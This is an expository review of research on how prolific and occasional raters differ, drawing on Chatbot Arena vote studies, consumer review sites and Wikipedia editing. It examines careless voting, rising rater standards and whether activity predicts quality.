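Some people vote without really comparing the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) call them apathetic voters in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. To simulate their effect, the researchers took 55,000 real votes, which they assumed were all sincere, and replaced some with random ones. They then recalculated the ranking of 64 models and tracked three of them.

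When a tenth of the votes were random, Mistral-7B fell from 36th place to 41st, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, and the third model kept its place. That many random votes have little effect on any one contest, since a model that sincere voters prefer 70% of the time would still win 68% of the time. But models in the middle of a ranking often have nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can move one of them past several others. The three models together also appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, which made their ranks less certain.

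Random votes only add noise, but careless voters who always chose the longer answer would add bias. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many votes on the site are careless, so their 10% figure is an assumption.

Nobody has measured whether frequent voters are more careless than occasional ones, but there are reasons to expect that most are more careful. Voting is unpaid, so people who find it tedious can stop. Chatbot Arena also reveals the models' names only after a vote, so a curious first-time visitor may press any button to see them. Someone who has voted a hundred times is more likely to care about the comparison itself.

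A few frequent voters, however, are very careless. Chiang and colleagues picked out 25 users by hand whose messages were repetitive or meaningless, including people who typed "hi" a hundred times. A person who votes on a hundred pairs of greetings has as much influence as about forty typical visitors, who cast two or three votes each. Careless prolific raters may therefore do more damage than careless occasional users, even if they are rarer.

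Odd voting is also easier to detect in prolific raters, as cheating is on 3D Arena. Chiang and colleagues ran a similar statistical test on 25 users who voted oddly and 25 who seemed normal, all with at least 50 votes. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 odd voters, who behaved normally some of the time.

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to measure how attentively each user chooses. OpenAI would take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If people in general prefer the stronger model's answers 70% of the time, an attentive user should choose them about 70% of the time and a careless one about 50%, with half-attentive users in between. OpenAI would train only on the choices of users who seemed attentive.

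This method needs a fair number of votes, since even after 25, luck alone can easily move a careless user's score ten points in either direction. It also works less well for unusual users. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be inattentive, or may ask simple questions that both models answer equally well. Cai and Li mostly assume that the models differ by the same amount for everyone, and suggest grouping similar users where this is false.

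*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates each voter's ability from how well their votes match the overall ranking. It leaves out people with too few votes on the grounds that their results tend to be less reliable. Having few votes certainly makes the estimate of a person's ability less reliable, but not necessarily the votes themselves. The rule would discard the vote of a nurse who votes only once, on a question about dressing a wound, even though she may be a better judge of that answer than anyone else on the site.

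## How do raters' standards change with experience?

People can become harder to please without becoming better judges. Someone who rejected one answer in six last year and rejects one in four today may have learned to spot faults or got used to better answers. A company can't easily tell which from its own ratings, because the assistant, its users and their requests all change at once. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Chatbot Arena votes on models that stayed the same.

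### Votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues kept 106 models that do not change after release, either dated versions such as gpt-4-0314 or open-weight models, which anyone can download. They left out 23 whose names could refer to a changing product. Their 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, covered 2,231 pairs of the 106 models. The voting was blind, so voters weren't simply reacting to a famous name.

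The researchers used a regression to test whether voters' use of "both are bad" changed over time for the same pair of models. It treats the chance of a "both are bad" vote on pair *p* in month *t* as *a<sub>p</sub>* + *b* × *t*. The baseline *a<sub>p</sub>* reflects how good the two models in that pair are, and *b* is the monthly change common to all pairs. Because each pair has its own baseline, *b* rises only if voters reject the same pair more often than they used to, not because weak models joined the site late.

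Raters' standards changed. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

Few pairs were on the site for long, so this trend comes mostly from many short, overlapping stretches. For the few pairs that spanned at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. In a simpler check, Chen and colleagues looked at the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. Rejections rose for all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average, so the direction of the change is clearer than its speed.

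Voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved, so the rise doesn't show in the site's overall figures. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that a typical one from the last month should score about 78% against a typical one from the first, counting a tie as half a win.

### Prompts, servers and buttons

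Voters might have rejected more answers because they were asking harder questions. The voting log omits the questions but records their language and length, whether they involve code or maths, and seven labels for features such as complexity. A language model assigned all the labels afterwards by the same criteria, so "complex" means the same in 2023 as in 2024. Adjusting for these features and for the length of the conversation lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. Among easy English questions with a single reply, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

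Labels can miss things, such as a puzzle that looks simple but isn't. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. They estimated that if a complete description of the questions could explain 10%, and the missing features worked in the same direction as the recorded ones, the trend would still be about one point a month.

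A company can also run an unchanged model with different hidden instructions or a tighter limit on answer length. The rise was 1.41 points a month for dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 2.12 for open-weight models. It was 1.16 for models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests that their settings hadn't changed much. This check would not detect a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

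Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether changes to the website explained the rise. Its developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times during the period. Among votes cast under the same version of the page, the rise was 1.03 points a month. Sudden jumps at the eleven largest changes were also no bigger, on average, than those on ordinary dates.

The trend persists in all of these checks, so voters themselves probably became harsher, but several checks shrink it by a third or more. Each check covers a different mix of votes, so the lower figures are not necessarily better estimates. Still, 1.71 could overstate how much of the change came from the voters.

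### Prolific voters and newcomers

If frequent voting were making people harsher, the most frequent voters should account for most of the drift. The table shows the drift in different groups of votes. As before, a "voter" is a network address.

| Votes on unchanged pairs | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Without the most active 1% of voters | 1.65 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
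| Same voter, adjusted for number of earlier votes | 1.50 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Leaving out the most active 1% of voters removes more than a fifth of the votes but barely changes the trend. Prolific voters were part of the trend but did not cause it. Returning voters became harsher over time, even towards a pair they had judged before. The estimate for repeated pairs is the highest in the table but the least certain, because it uses fewer than 12,000 votes.

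Voting experience seems to account for a small part of the change in voters' standards. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduces the rise among returning voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so about four-fifths of the rise was associated with the passage of time rather than voting experience. Within the same calendar month, votes by people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers, which is about as much as the average voter's standard rose in six weeks.

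Even this gap may not come from experience. The comparison mixes different people with the same people at different stages, and fussy people may be more likely to keep voting.

Newcomers also grew harsher. Someone casting a first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a first-time voter judging the same pair in May 2023. These later newcomers probably formed their expectations outside the site, perhaps by using ChatGPT at work, but Chen and colleagues had no record of which other assistants people used.

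This makes replacing prolific raters a less attractive remedy for habituation. A company that did so every month would avoid the small extra harshness that goes with experience, but the new raters would start with higher standards.

Identifying voters by network address can confuse newcomers with returning voters. If one employee leaves an office and another starts voting from the same address, they will look like one voter, who may seem to become harsher although neither person has changed. Someone who has voted for months and then moves house will look like a newcomer. These errors could shift the figures for either group, but they don't affect the overall trend, which doesn't depend on who cast each vote.

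### A higher bar and a steady ranking

Voters rejected more answers in 2024, but they did not change their minds about which models were better. "Both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed at about two-thirds.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A voter judges the quality of each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If even the better answer falls below it, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise, the voter chooses the better one.

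Suppose a voter compares the same two models 100 times, scoring answers out of 10 and accepting any that score at least 5. Ignoring ties, the voter rejects both answers in 10 comparisons, the stronger model wins 60, and the weaker one wins 30. The voter then raises the threshold to 6. In 15 of the comparisons that had a winner, the better answer scored at least 5 but below 6, so the voter now rejects both. If the stronger model had won 10 of those 15, it now wins 50 of the remaining 75. Its share of wins is still two-thirds, but the number of comparisons in which the voter rejects both answers has risen from 10 to 25.

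A higher threshold leaves the stronger model's share of wins unchanged only if the contests that drop out were won in about the same proportions as those that remain. If the weaker model had won all 15 of the contests that dropped out, the stronger one would now win 60 of 75, or 80%. The proportions seem to have been about the same in 2024, but during 2023 the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. The 2023 figures are based on relatively few votes and a small set of early models.

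The idea that standards follow experience comes from the American psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a mental average of the similar things they have met. For example, a mild day feels warm in January and cool in July. As assistants improve, the average rises, and an answer that seemed impressive in 2023 becomes disappointing. But voters choosing between two answers on a screen need no remembered standard, because they can compare the answers directly.

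If the standard is a long-run average, one excellent answer should hardly move it. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. When the researchers compared each voter's votes with one another, they found that voters were slightly milder after seeing a strong model. The change in standards seems to build up over many encounters, on the site or elsewhere.

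Voters may instead have kept the same threshold but read more closely and noticed more faults. We can't tell from the votes whether they had a higher threshold or read more closely, because both lead to more rejections. Closer reading might also have helped voters pick the stronger model more often, but they didn't pick it more often. That is only weak evidence against closer reading, since a voter who notices the same mistake in both answers will reject both without learning which is better.

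It is also unknown whether standards have kept rising since August 2024. Chatbot Arena voters are interested enough in AI to compare models for fun, so other users' standards may have changed more slowly.

### Acquired tastes

On Chatbot Arena, voters became harsher with experience but kept roughly the same ranking. In other fields, experience also changes what people prefer. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) studied this using about 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films from five collections of online reviews.

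The researchers inferred experience from reviewers' ratings instead of counting their reviews. They built five versions of a system that predicts ratings, one for each level of experience, and assigned each review to the version that predicted its rating best. A reviewer could stay at the same level or move up over time, but never down. They alternated between adjusting the versions and reassigning the reviews until the assignments stopped changing. Some reviewers started at the top level, and others never reached it despite writing many reviews.

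In McAuley and Leskovec's study, an "experienced" reviewer is someone who rates the way people tend to rate later in their reviewing lives. They tracked individual progress only for people with at least 50 ratings and treated everyone else as a single group, so their results are mainly about how prolific raters change, not how they differ from occasional ones.

Ratings from reviewers at the top experience level were the easiest to predict in four of the five collections and nearly the easiest in the fifth. But in three collections, reviewers one level below the top were the hardest to predict. Experienced reviewers also agreed with each other more when they rated the same product.

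Experienced reviewers may agree because they have acquired the same tastes, rather than because their judgment has improved. On the website RateBeer, beginners gave higher ratings than experienced reviewers to almost all lagers, while experienced reviewers gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales, which tend to be bitter with hops. Ratings from people who have learned to enjoy bitterness would be a good guide for a specialist beer shop, but a poor one for somebody buying drinks for a wedding.

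McAuley and Leskovec are careful not to claim that experienced reviewers are more accurate. They found that beginners and experienced reviewers usually liked and disliked the same products, but experienced reviewers felt more strongly. Both groups on RateBeer disliked Bud Light, for example, but experienced reviewers disliked it more. The two groups' ratings of individual beers differed by up to half a star, though the gaps for whole styles were much smaller. On a five-point scale, experienced reviewers rated pale lagers about 0.11 points lower than beginners did, and double IPAs, a strong and hoppy style, about 0.03 points higher.

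Part of this pattern may be circular. The "best" beers are those with the highest average ratings, which experienced reviewers help to set. If they love a beer that beginners don't, their ratings raise its average, and it then looks like a fine beer that beginners have yet to appreciate. The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that beginners give everything a middling score, because the two groups' ratings had similar averages and a similar overall spread. In the wine reviews, experienced people showed no special preference for the highest-rated products.

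Selection may also explain some of the agreement. People who later stopped reviewing started at about the same level as those who stayed, but moved up more slowly. Perhaps people whose tastes did not develop in the usual direction lost interest in the site. Careless crowdworkers may leave because requesters reject their work, but beer reviewers who still prefer lager are not making a mistake. If such reviewers leave, those who remain will agree more without having become more accurate.

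Raters can become less extreme with experience. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing Experts’ Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, found this pattern for hotels and restaurants. On TripAdvisor, reviewers at the two highest contributor levels gave ratings an average of 1.33 stars from the middle of the five-star scale, compared with 1.59 for those at the two lowest. Experienced reviewers rated excellent hotels lower and mediocre ones higher than less experienced reviewers did.

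Experienced hotel reviewers give less extreme ratings than occasional ones. This may be partly because occasional reviewers write only when a stay was wonderful or terrible, but individual reviewers' ratings also became more moderate as they wrote more. In an experiment, people who had just rated five restaurants gave less extreme ratings to a described meal than people who had rated two. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers consider more aspects of a visit, and few hotels are perfect or awful in every respect.

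The two studies define experience differently, and a hotel stay has more separate parts than a glass of beer. Either pattern could apply to chat assistants. An experienced user might come to despise padding, as beer reviewers despise Bud Light, or might forgive a clumsy style because the facts are right. Even if experience makes users more moderate, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't show it, because a user who thinks an answer is accurate but too long must choose one or the other, or leave no rating.

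### Learning or distortion?

Some standards should change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has become rare.

Users of chat assistants could reasonably expect better writing in 2024 than in 2023, but the standard for whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy should not change. If experienced raters reject a correct answer about the medicine's safety because other assistants write more elegantly, their ratings may be useful for judging style but are wrong about safety.

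Levari and colleagues asked people whether each of 1,000 dots was blue, and made blue dots rarer after the first 200. People began to call purple dots blue, even when they were warned in advance or paid to be consistent. People reviewing proposals for scientific studies also rejected more of the ambiguous ones as unethical proposals became rarer. Someone who uses a good assistant every day may similarly start to count awkward answers as bad once seriously wrong ones become rare.

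Telling people whether they are right changes how their standards shift but does not stop the shift. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback. Without it, people again called more dots blue when blue became rare. With feedback after every answer, they called fewer dots blue and missed some real ones. Their threshold for saying "blue" moved, while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. Chatbot users get no feedback on their ratings, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback.

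Raters' standards may become harsher because they learn to notice flaws that newcomers often miss. Suppose an assistant ends every answer with a summary. A first-time user may find this thorough, while someone who has read a thousand answers knows the summaries add nothing and dislikes them. If most newcomers would come to agree after a few weeks, the experienced user's thumbs-down predicts what they will want. On Chatbot Arena, newcomers arrived with higher standards each month, which shows that such a change can spread well beyond the most active voters.

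On the other reading, the summary is helpful and the experienced user is just tired of it. Many people use an assistant only occasionally and may never tire of the summary, so removing it would please the people who rate most but make the assistant worse for everyone else. The choice between these readings depends partly on how many users will ever come to share the experienced rater's taste, which a company could investigate by following new users over time.

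Experience can also dull the feelings that some ratings are supposed to capture. *Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 700,000 consumers, found that people reacted less emotionally as they gained expertise in things they enjoyed. Wine and beer reviewers used less emotional language with each drink they reviewed, whether or not they liked it, according to Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021). In one experiment, a short photography course had the same effect, though a small one, on people who applied what they had learned. The gap between experts and novices disappeared when the researchers asked people to focus on their feelings. A company that wants to know whether a bedtime story is moving might therefore learn more by asking experienced raters how it made them feel than by asking whether it is good.

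Raters' judgments sometimes change for reasons other than learning or habituation. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, people changed their choice 6–20% of the time, more often when the decision was difficult. Some people's later choices depended on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or had found a shortcut. Other people's choices varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from fatigue, and acknowledge that choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

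Ratings of chatbot answers can also change because people have no stable preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which people gave different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. In 57% of them, the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer, and they could conflict. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had changed. The sample was small, about 44 cases, but it suggests that experience does not explain every change in a rating.

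A company can correct for shifting standards when it evaluates its own products. Chen and colleagues found that rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, so a company tracking one of those 17 might have thought the model was getting worse. For each model, they then measured the monthly change on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping an old version of its assistant in its tests. It should also keep the unadjusted figures, because users who now expect more really are less satisfied.

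Neither set of figures would show whether harsher raters are noticing real faults. Chen and colleagues propose that future research plant faulty answers among sound ones, which would help settle this. Raters who had learned to spot faults would reject more of the faulty answers but no more of the sound ones. If they rejected more of both, their standards would have risen without their judgment improving.

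## What do Wikipedia's most active editors show about volume and quality?

Other volunteers can keep, rewrite or delete any Wikipedia edit, which gives at least a rough sign of whether the editor did good work. Chatbot ratings come with no such sign of whether the rater judged well. Wikipedia also saves every version of every article, along with the editor's username or, for unregistered editors, their network address, so researchers can compare the work of people who edit thousands of times with that of people who edit once.

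### Who writes Wikipedia?

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales held that a small core of users did most of the work. He cited figures from December 2004 in which 2.5% of registered users had made half of the edits (Kittur, Chi and colleagues, *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*). In 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz replied that edits were the wrong thing to count. He looked at how the text of several articles had grown and concluded that an outsider typically adds a chunk of information in one go, which insiders then tidy up in many small edits. He wrote that insiders make most of the edits, but "it's the outsiders who provide nearly all of the content" (quoted in Laboratorium, *Best Passage on Wikipedia I Have Read Today*, 2006).

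Kittur and colleagues analyzed 58 million revisions to the English Wikipedia, made up to July 2006. They looked first at the 967 administrators, trusted volunteers with extra powers, who had made an average of 12,280 edits each. The administrators' share of all edits fell from 59% in late 2002 to 10% in 2006. They had not slowed down, but the number of people with fewer than 100 edits had grown much faster. During 2005, the administrators' share of edits dropped from about 30% to 10%, while their share of words added or removed stayed at about 30%.

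On the narrower question of who supplies new text, the evidence is against Swartz. Editors with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86 words for every word they removed, while those with more than 10,000 added 1.81. Vandalism may distort this comparison, because a newcomer who blanks a page removes thousands of words and the veteran who restores it appears to add them. Kittur and colleagues found that excluding such restorations made little difference to the veterans' share of changed words, but they don't report the same check for the ratio of words added to words removed.

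Other researchers doubt that the core declined. Kittur and colleagues sorted people by their lifetime number of edits, so someone who had joined recently and was editing heavily still counted as a minor contributor. Felipe Ortega, whom *The elites and bourgeoisie* quotes, measured inequality month by month and found it stable over four years. In the ten largest language editions, it settled at 80–85% on the Gini scale, where 0% means that everyone contributes equally and 100% means that one person does everything. Both results can be true if the number of editors grows. With ten times as many editors, the top 1% contains ten times as many people and can keep its share of the work while the original few hundred veterans lose theirs.

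*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) credits editors for each word they wrote every time a reader opens a page containing it, because a word matters little if nobody reads it. Someone who writes 50 words in an article that people open 10,000 times gets 500,000 "persistent word views", while someone who writes 5,000 words about a village that 20 people look up gets 100,000. Credit stops when another editor deletes the word. If someone restores deleted text, the original writers start getting credit again, but the person who restored it gets none.

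By this measure, the 10% of editors with the most edits supplied 86% of what readers saw, and the top 0.1%, about 4,200 people, supplied 44%. That strongly supports Wales, but the top 10% was a large group of about 420,000 people, who can't have averaged more than about 140 edits each, since there were only 58 million edits. The method also favours insiders a little, because an editor who moves a paragraph from one article to another takes over the credit for its words. And it favours people who joined early, because readers had years to see their sentences.

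The top editors by number of edits differed considerably from the top editors by word views, meaning how often people read their words. Bots, programs that do routine maintenance, held nine of the top ten places by edits and none of the top ten by word views. Only three of the ten most-read editors were among the top 50 by edits. Activity and influence on readers go together across millions of editors, but the very top of an activity ranking can consist mostly of contributors who write almost nothing.

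### People who edit once

None of these figures shows whose work is better. The most direct comparison of one-time and repeat contributors comes from Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009), in *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, who drew a random sample of 7,058 contributors to the French and Dutch editions. About half had registered accounts. For each person, the researchers took the version of an article that the person had saved and counted how many of its characters were still there on 1 March 2005. They divided this by the length of the article on that date. For people with several edits, they added up the surviving characters and the article lengths before dividing:

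retention = surviving characters, summed over edits ÷ characters in the articles, summed over edits

The average was 72%. The table shows retention after adjustment for language, the length of the article and the length of the edit.

| Number of edits | Anonymous | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 68% |
| Two or more | 71% | 73% |

Anthony and colleagues expected committed, registered editors to do best and were surprised by how well anonymous one-time editors did. They call these one-time editors Good Samaritans and suggest that some are readers who notice a typo and fix it, while others are experts who improve the article on their own subject, have no interest in a reputation on Wikipedia, and never come back.

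The six-point gap among one-time editors is unlikely to be chance, but the two-point gap in the second row could be. Both are small compared with the differences between individuals, whose retention rates had a standard deviation of 29 points. The researchers' full model, which included article length, explained only about 8% of the variation, so how often a person had edited was, on its own, a very poor predictor of whether their work would last.

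Anonymous contributors' retention fell as their number of edits rose, while registered users' retention rose at first and then fell. The peak is at four or five edits according to the published coefficients, but these are rounded so heavily that it could be anywhere from two to about thirty. Nobody in the sample had more than 50 edits, so even the most active were keen beginners rather than the veterans Kittur and colleagues counted.

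Retention is an odd measure of quality because it credits people with text they left alone. Someone who corrects a comma in a 4,000-character article gets a nearly perfect score if the rest of the article stays unchanged. Anthony and colleagues defend this by arguing that an editor who leaves a passage unchanged has at least tacitly accepted it. The rule favors people who make small corrections. The typical anonymous edit added about 50 characters and the typical registered one about 150, and shorter edits had higher retention. The adjustment for length helps, but the measure treats 50 characters the same whether they correct a spelling or the date of a battle.

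An editor's score also drops when others add to the article later. In the researchers' worked example, a version with 62 characters scores 83% after the article grows to 75 characters, even though all of its text survives. Someone who starts a short article that others expand tenfold would get a very poor score for a contribution that was probably useful. The researchers also didn't adjust for the age of an edit. People with many edits have often been editing for longer, so others have had more time to rewrite their work. This could explain some of the decline in scores among the busier registered users.

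The identities of the Good Samaritans are also uncertain because network addresses don't reliably identify people on Wikipedia, just as they don't on Chatbot Arena. Some may have been frequent editors who used several addresses, or registered veterans who forgot to log in.

The 74% is therefore better evidence that one-time editors seldom do harm than that they write well. Even so, it counts against discarding contributions from people without a track record, because a filter that admitted only established accounts would have removed work that lasted at least as long as the work it kept.

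### The first day

Prolific editors may be better because they have practised, or because they were different to begin with. In *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (2009), Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen compared a small group of power editors, whom they call Wikipedians, with everyone else. The power editors' contributions lasted longer, and they cited the community's norms more often to justify them. They also did significantly more work than other editors from their first day. Their activity started high, dropped a little, and then stayed fairly high for the rest of their time on the site.

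Future power editors already did more than other editors on their first day. Experience on Wikipedia can't explain that difference, so selection must account for at least that part of the gap in activity. But it doesn't follow that their first-day work was also better.

Researchers could make the same comparison with votes on Chatbot Arena. They could compare the first votes of people who went on to cast hundreds with the only votes of people who never returned, on the same pairs of models in the same month. More voting could not have caused a difference already present in those first votes, but it might have caused one that appeared only later.

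*A Jury of Your Peers* (2009), by Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, is the better test of whether practice improves quality. It studied about 1.4 million edits by registered users of the English Wikipedia and recorded which ones other people reverted, or undid by restoring an earlier version. Across the whole sample, the chance of a revert fell with each week since the editor's first edit. Most of that drop came from the departure of people whose work others kept rejecting, much as weak crowdworkers leave when requesters turn down their work. Among editors who lasted at least a year, the revert rate started low and hardly changed.

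The evidence against learning is not entirely consistent. Having completed more editing sessions still predicted fewer reverts after Halfaker and colleagues allowed for how long each person would stay, and they call the support for a benefit of experience "mixed". But among editors who lasted at least three months, the chance of a revert rose slightly over time. They think editors may grow bolder, since long-serving ones were a little more likely to remove well-established text.

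An editor's recent record was much more informative than length of service. An editor's next edit was more likely to be reverted if others had reverted a larger share of that person's last 20. It was less likely to be reverted if the words in those 20 edits had survived many later revisions. Hata and colleagues found something similar among crowdworkers, whose first few tasks gave a good idea of their later accuracy. In both settings, the quality of someone's past work is more useful to know than the amount.

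However, editors do not always revert an edit because it is poor. Halfaker and colleagues found that editors were more likely to undo an edit if it removed words by people who had been active on the article in the previous two weeks. When it removed the words of several such people, the chance of a revert could reach about half. This held for both experienced and inexperienced editors, and the number of words removed did not explain it. Many editors evidently treat articles as their own, although Wikipedia officially discourages this.

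Prolific editors are more often present to defend their text, so it may last longer than its quality deserves. This complicates every study that uses survival as a measure of quality. Suppose a retired engineer deletes a mistaken paragraph about bridges, and the regular editor who wrote it restores it an hour later. The regular's paragraph survives, and the engineer's edit counts as a failure.

### Awards for quantity

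The finding that power editors' contributions last longer does not hold in every study. For *Public Good Superstars* (2024), Hergueux, Algan and colleagues recruited 730 logged-in editors through a banner on Wikipedia in December 2011 and followed their work until November 2020. They classed an editor as a "superstar" if another editor had ever given them a Barnstar, a badge that Wikipedians award each other for good work. Almost half of the sample were superstars. The median superstar made 3,222 edits over the nine years, compared with 167 for the median casual editor.

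The superstars' words survived an average of 7 later revisions, compared with 9.6 for the casual editors' words. Across the sample, people who added more text tended to write text that didn't last as long (a correlation of −0.28). Persistence also declined slowly over the years, by about the same amount in both groups, so neither group showed signs of improving with practice.

Hergueux and colleagues think that some editors trade quality for quantity because quantity is easier for other people to see. Anyone can look up an editor's number of edits, and Wikipedia publishes rankings, but finding out how well someone's sentences have held up takes work. To test the idea, the researchers paid 510 people to read the editors' profile pages and rate how much each editor seemed to advertise their skills and achievements. Editors with high scores contributed far more, but by the researchers' estimate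 their words survived 38% fewer revisions. The number of Barnstars an editor had received was correlated with their number of edits but not with how long their text lasted.

In an experiment at the start of the study, each participant had $10 and decided how much to keep and how much to put into a shared pot that benefited a group of four. Casual editors gave about half on average, more than a comparison group of students, and superstars gave slightly more than casual editors. This suggests that the superstars were not selfish people chasing badges.

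The conflict with Panciera and colleagues probably comes largely from different definitions of a casual editor. A person with 167 edits who logs in and volunteers for a study is an experienced contributor by most standards, so Hergueux and colleagues were largely comparing very prolific editors with fairly prolific ones. We can learn little from their sample about people who edit once. Persistence scores also depend on how often an article is revised, since a word can't survive more revisions than its article receives. An editor who writes about obscure beetles may score badly only because nobody else has edited the articles. Halfaker and colleagues, who used a similar measure, checked for this problem and found that it made little difference, but they studied different editors.

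Users of ChatGPT or Claude have no such incentive to give many ratings, because nobody else can see how many they give. A company that encouraged feedback with badges or a public ranking would create one. It would probably get more ratings, and some would come from people rating responses just to move up the ranking.

### Rules and political slant

Prolific editors might also remake Wikipedia to suit themselves. Sorin Adam Matei and Brian Britt analysed the site's first ten years and found that the top 1% of editors had created about 80% of the content, according to Purdue University's *Wikipedia’s 1%* (2017). Matei says these editors set the agenda and are driven by a sense of mission. But roughly 40% of them drop out of the top 1% every five weeks, he told Vice.

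Writing 80% of the text is itself a kind of influence, but the figure does not show that other people would have written different articles. A later study by Matei, Abu Jabal and Bertino (2018), *Social-collaborative determinants of content quality in online knowledge production systems*, compared the dominance and stability of the leading group with content quality, week by week. On Wikipedia, quality was higher when a few people did more of the work, and in the site's mature phase it was also higher when the same people stayed in the leading group. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, quality was highest at intermediate levels of dominance and stability. Matei and colleagues write that long-serving elites establish norms and practices, but they measured how much these people did and how long they stayed, not what norms they set. The Wikipedia quality scores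 also came from software that imitates the site's own grading of articles, so if core editors do set the standards, their work would tend to score well.

Kittur and colleagues quote Wales as saying he spent a lot of time listening to the "four or five hundred" top users, and point out that Wikipedia's developers might then build tools mainly for that group. Editors' habit of restoring their own words also favors people who are always present over people who visit once. Hergueux and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 400,000 reverts, which found that reverts discouraged newcomers in particular. But newcomers who kept editing after a revert later made better edits, so correction seems to teach people something that repetition alone does not.

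The evidence on political slant is more favorable to experienced editors. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) placed articles on US politics and their contributors on a scale from Democratic to Republican. The data cover more than a decade of changes to over 70,000 articles by more than two million registered contributors, according to Greenstein's *Wikipedia and Political Discourse* (Digitopoly, 2016). People tended to edit articles that leaned the opposite way from themselves. Experienced contributors became less slanted over time, and the most biased of them changed the most.

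Some of that last result may be regression to the mean. Some of the editors with the most extreme early contributions will have made unusually partisan first edits by chance, and their later edits will look milder even if their views haven't changed.

Content may have become more moderate without people's views changing much. A later paper, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, separates two possible reasons for the moderation. Biased people may contribute less, or they may tone down what they write. Changes in who was contributing accounted for 80–90% of the moderation, so any softening of individual editors over long service played a minor part.

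Greenstein and Zhu found that articles with more contributors were more neutral, but most articles received little attention and moved only slightly from their initial slant. The first person to write about a minor politician may therefore influence the article's slant for years.

The articles became more moderate mainly because biased editors contributed less, rather than because those editors became less biased with experience. A company therefore has less reason to hope that its prolific raters will become less biased as they rate more chat responses. It also can't expect biased raters to rate less, since nothing about thumbs buttons would make them do so.

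### Edits and ratings

Wikipedia editors constantly review each other's work. They see changes at once, follow articles they care about, and can undo a bad edit with a few clicks. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that 42% of damage was repaired before more than one reader had seen it, although 11% lasted beyond 100 views. A chatbot rating is private and nobody corrects it, so new raters can't learn from corrections as new Wikipedia editors might learn from reverts.

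The review also means that an occasional contributor doesn't need to write well. On Swartz's account, an outsider can supply a clumsy paragraph of useful facts because insiders will fix the formatting and grammar, so Wikipedia doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of contributor. Prolific raters can't improve other people's ratings in this way. If a nurse gives a thumbs-down to advice about a dressing, they can't refine it into a better judgment, and the company can only count it, weight it or ignore it.

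Most edits also don't judge other people's work as ratings do. A thumbs-down is more like a revert, so Halfaker and colleagues' finding about reverts is more relevant here than the figures on surviving text. They found that active editors judge changes partly by whose words are removed. Chatbot users didn't write the answers they rate, so they have no text of their own to protect. They may still favour a company or a style, but blind voting removes at least the company bias.

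Keeping ratings private also has advantages. A Wikipedia newcomer whose taste differs from the regulars' may lose an argument, have the edit reverted and give up. A chatbot user with unusual taste can keep rating for years without opposition. The regulars can outnumber this user in the data, but they can't delete the ratings or drive the user away, so the company's records keep disagreements that Wikipedia editors would have settled, for better or worse.

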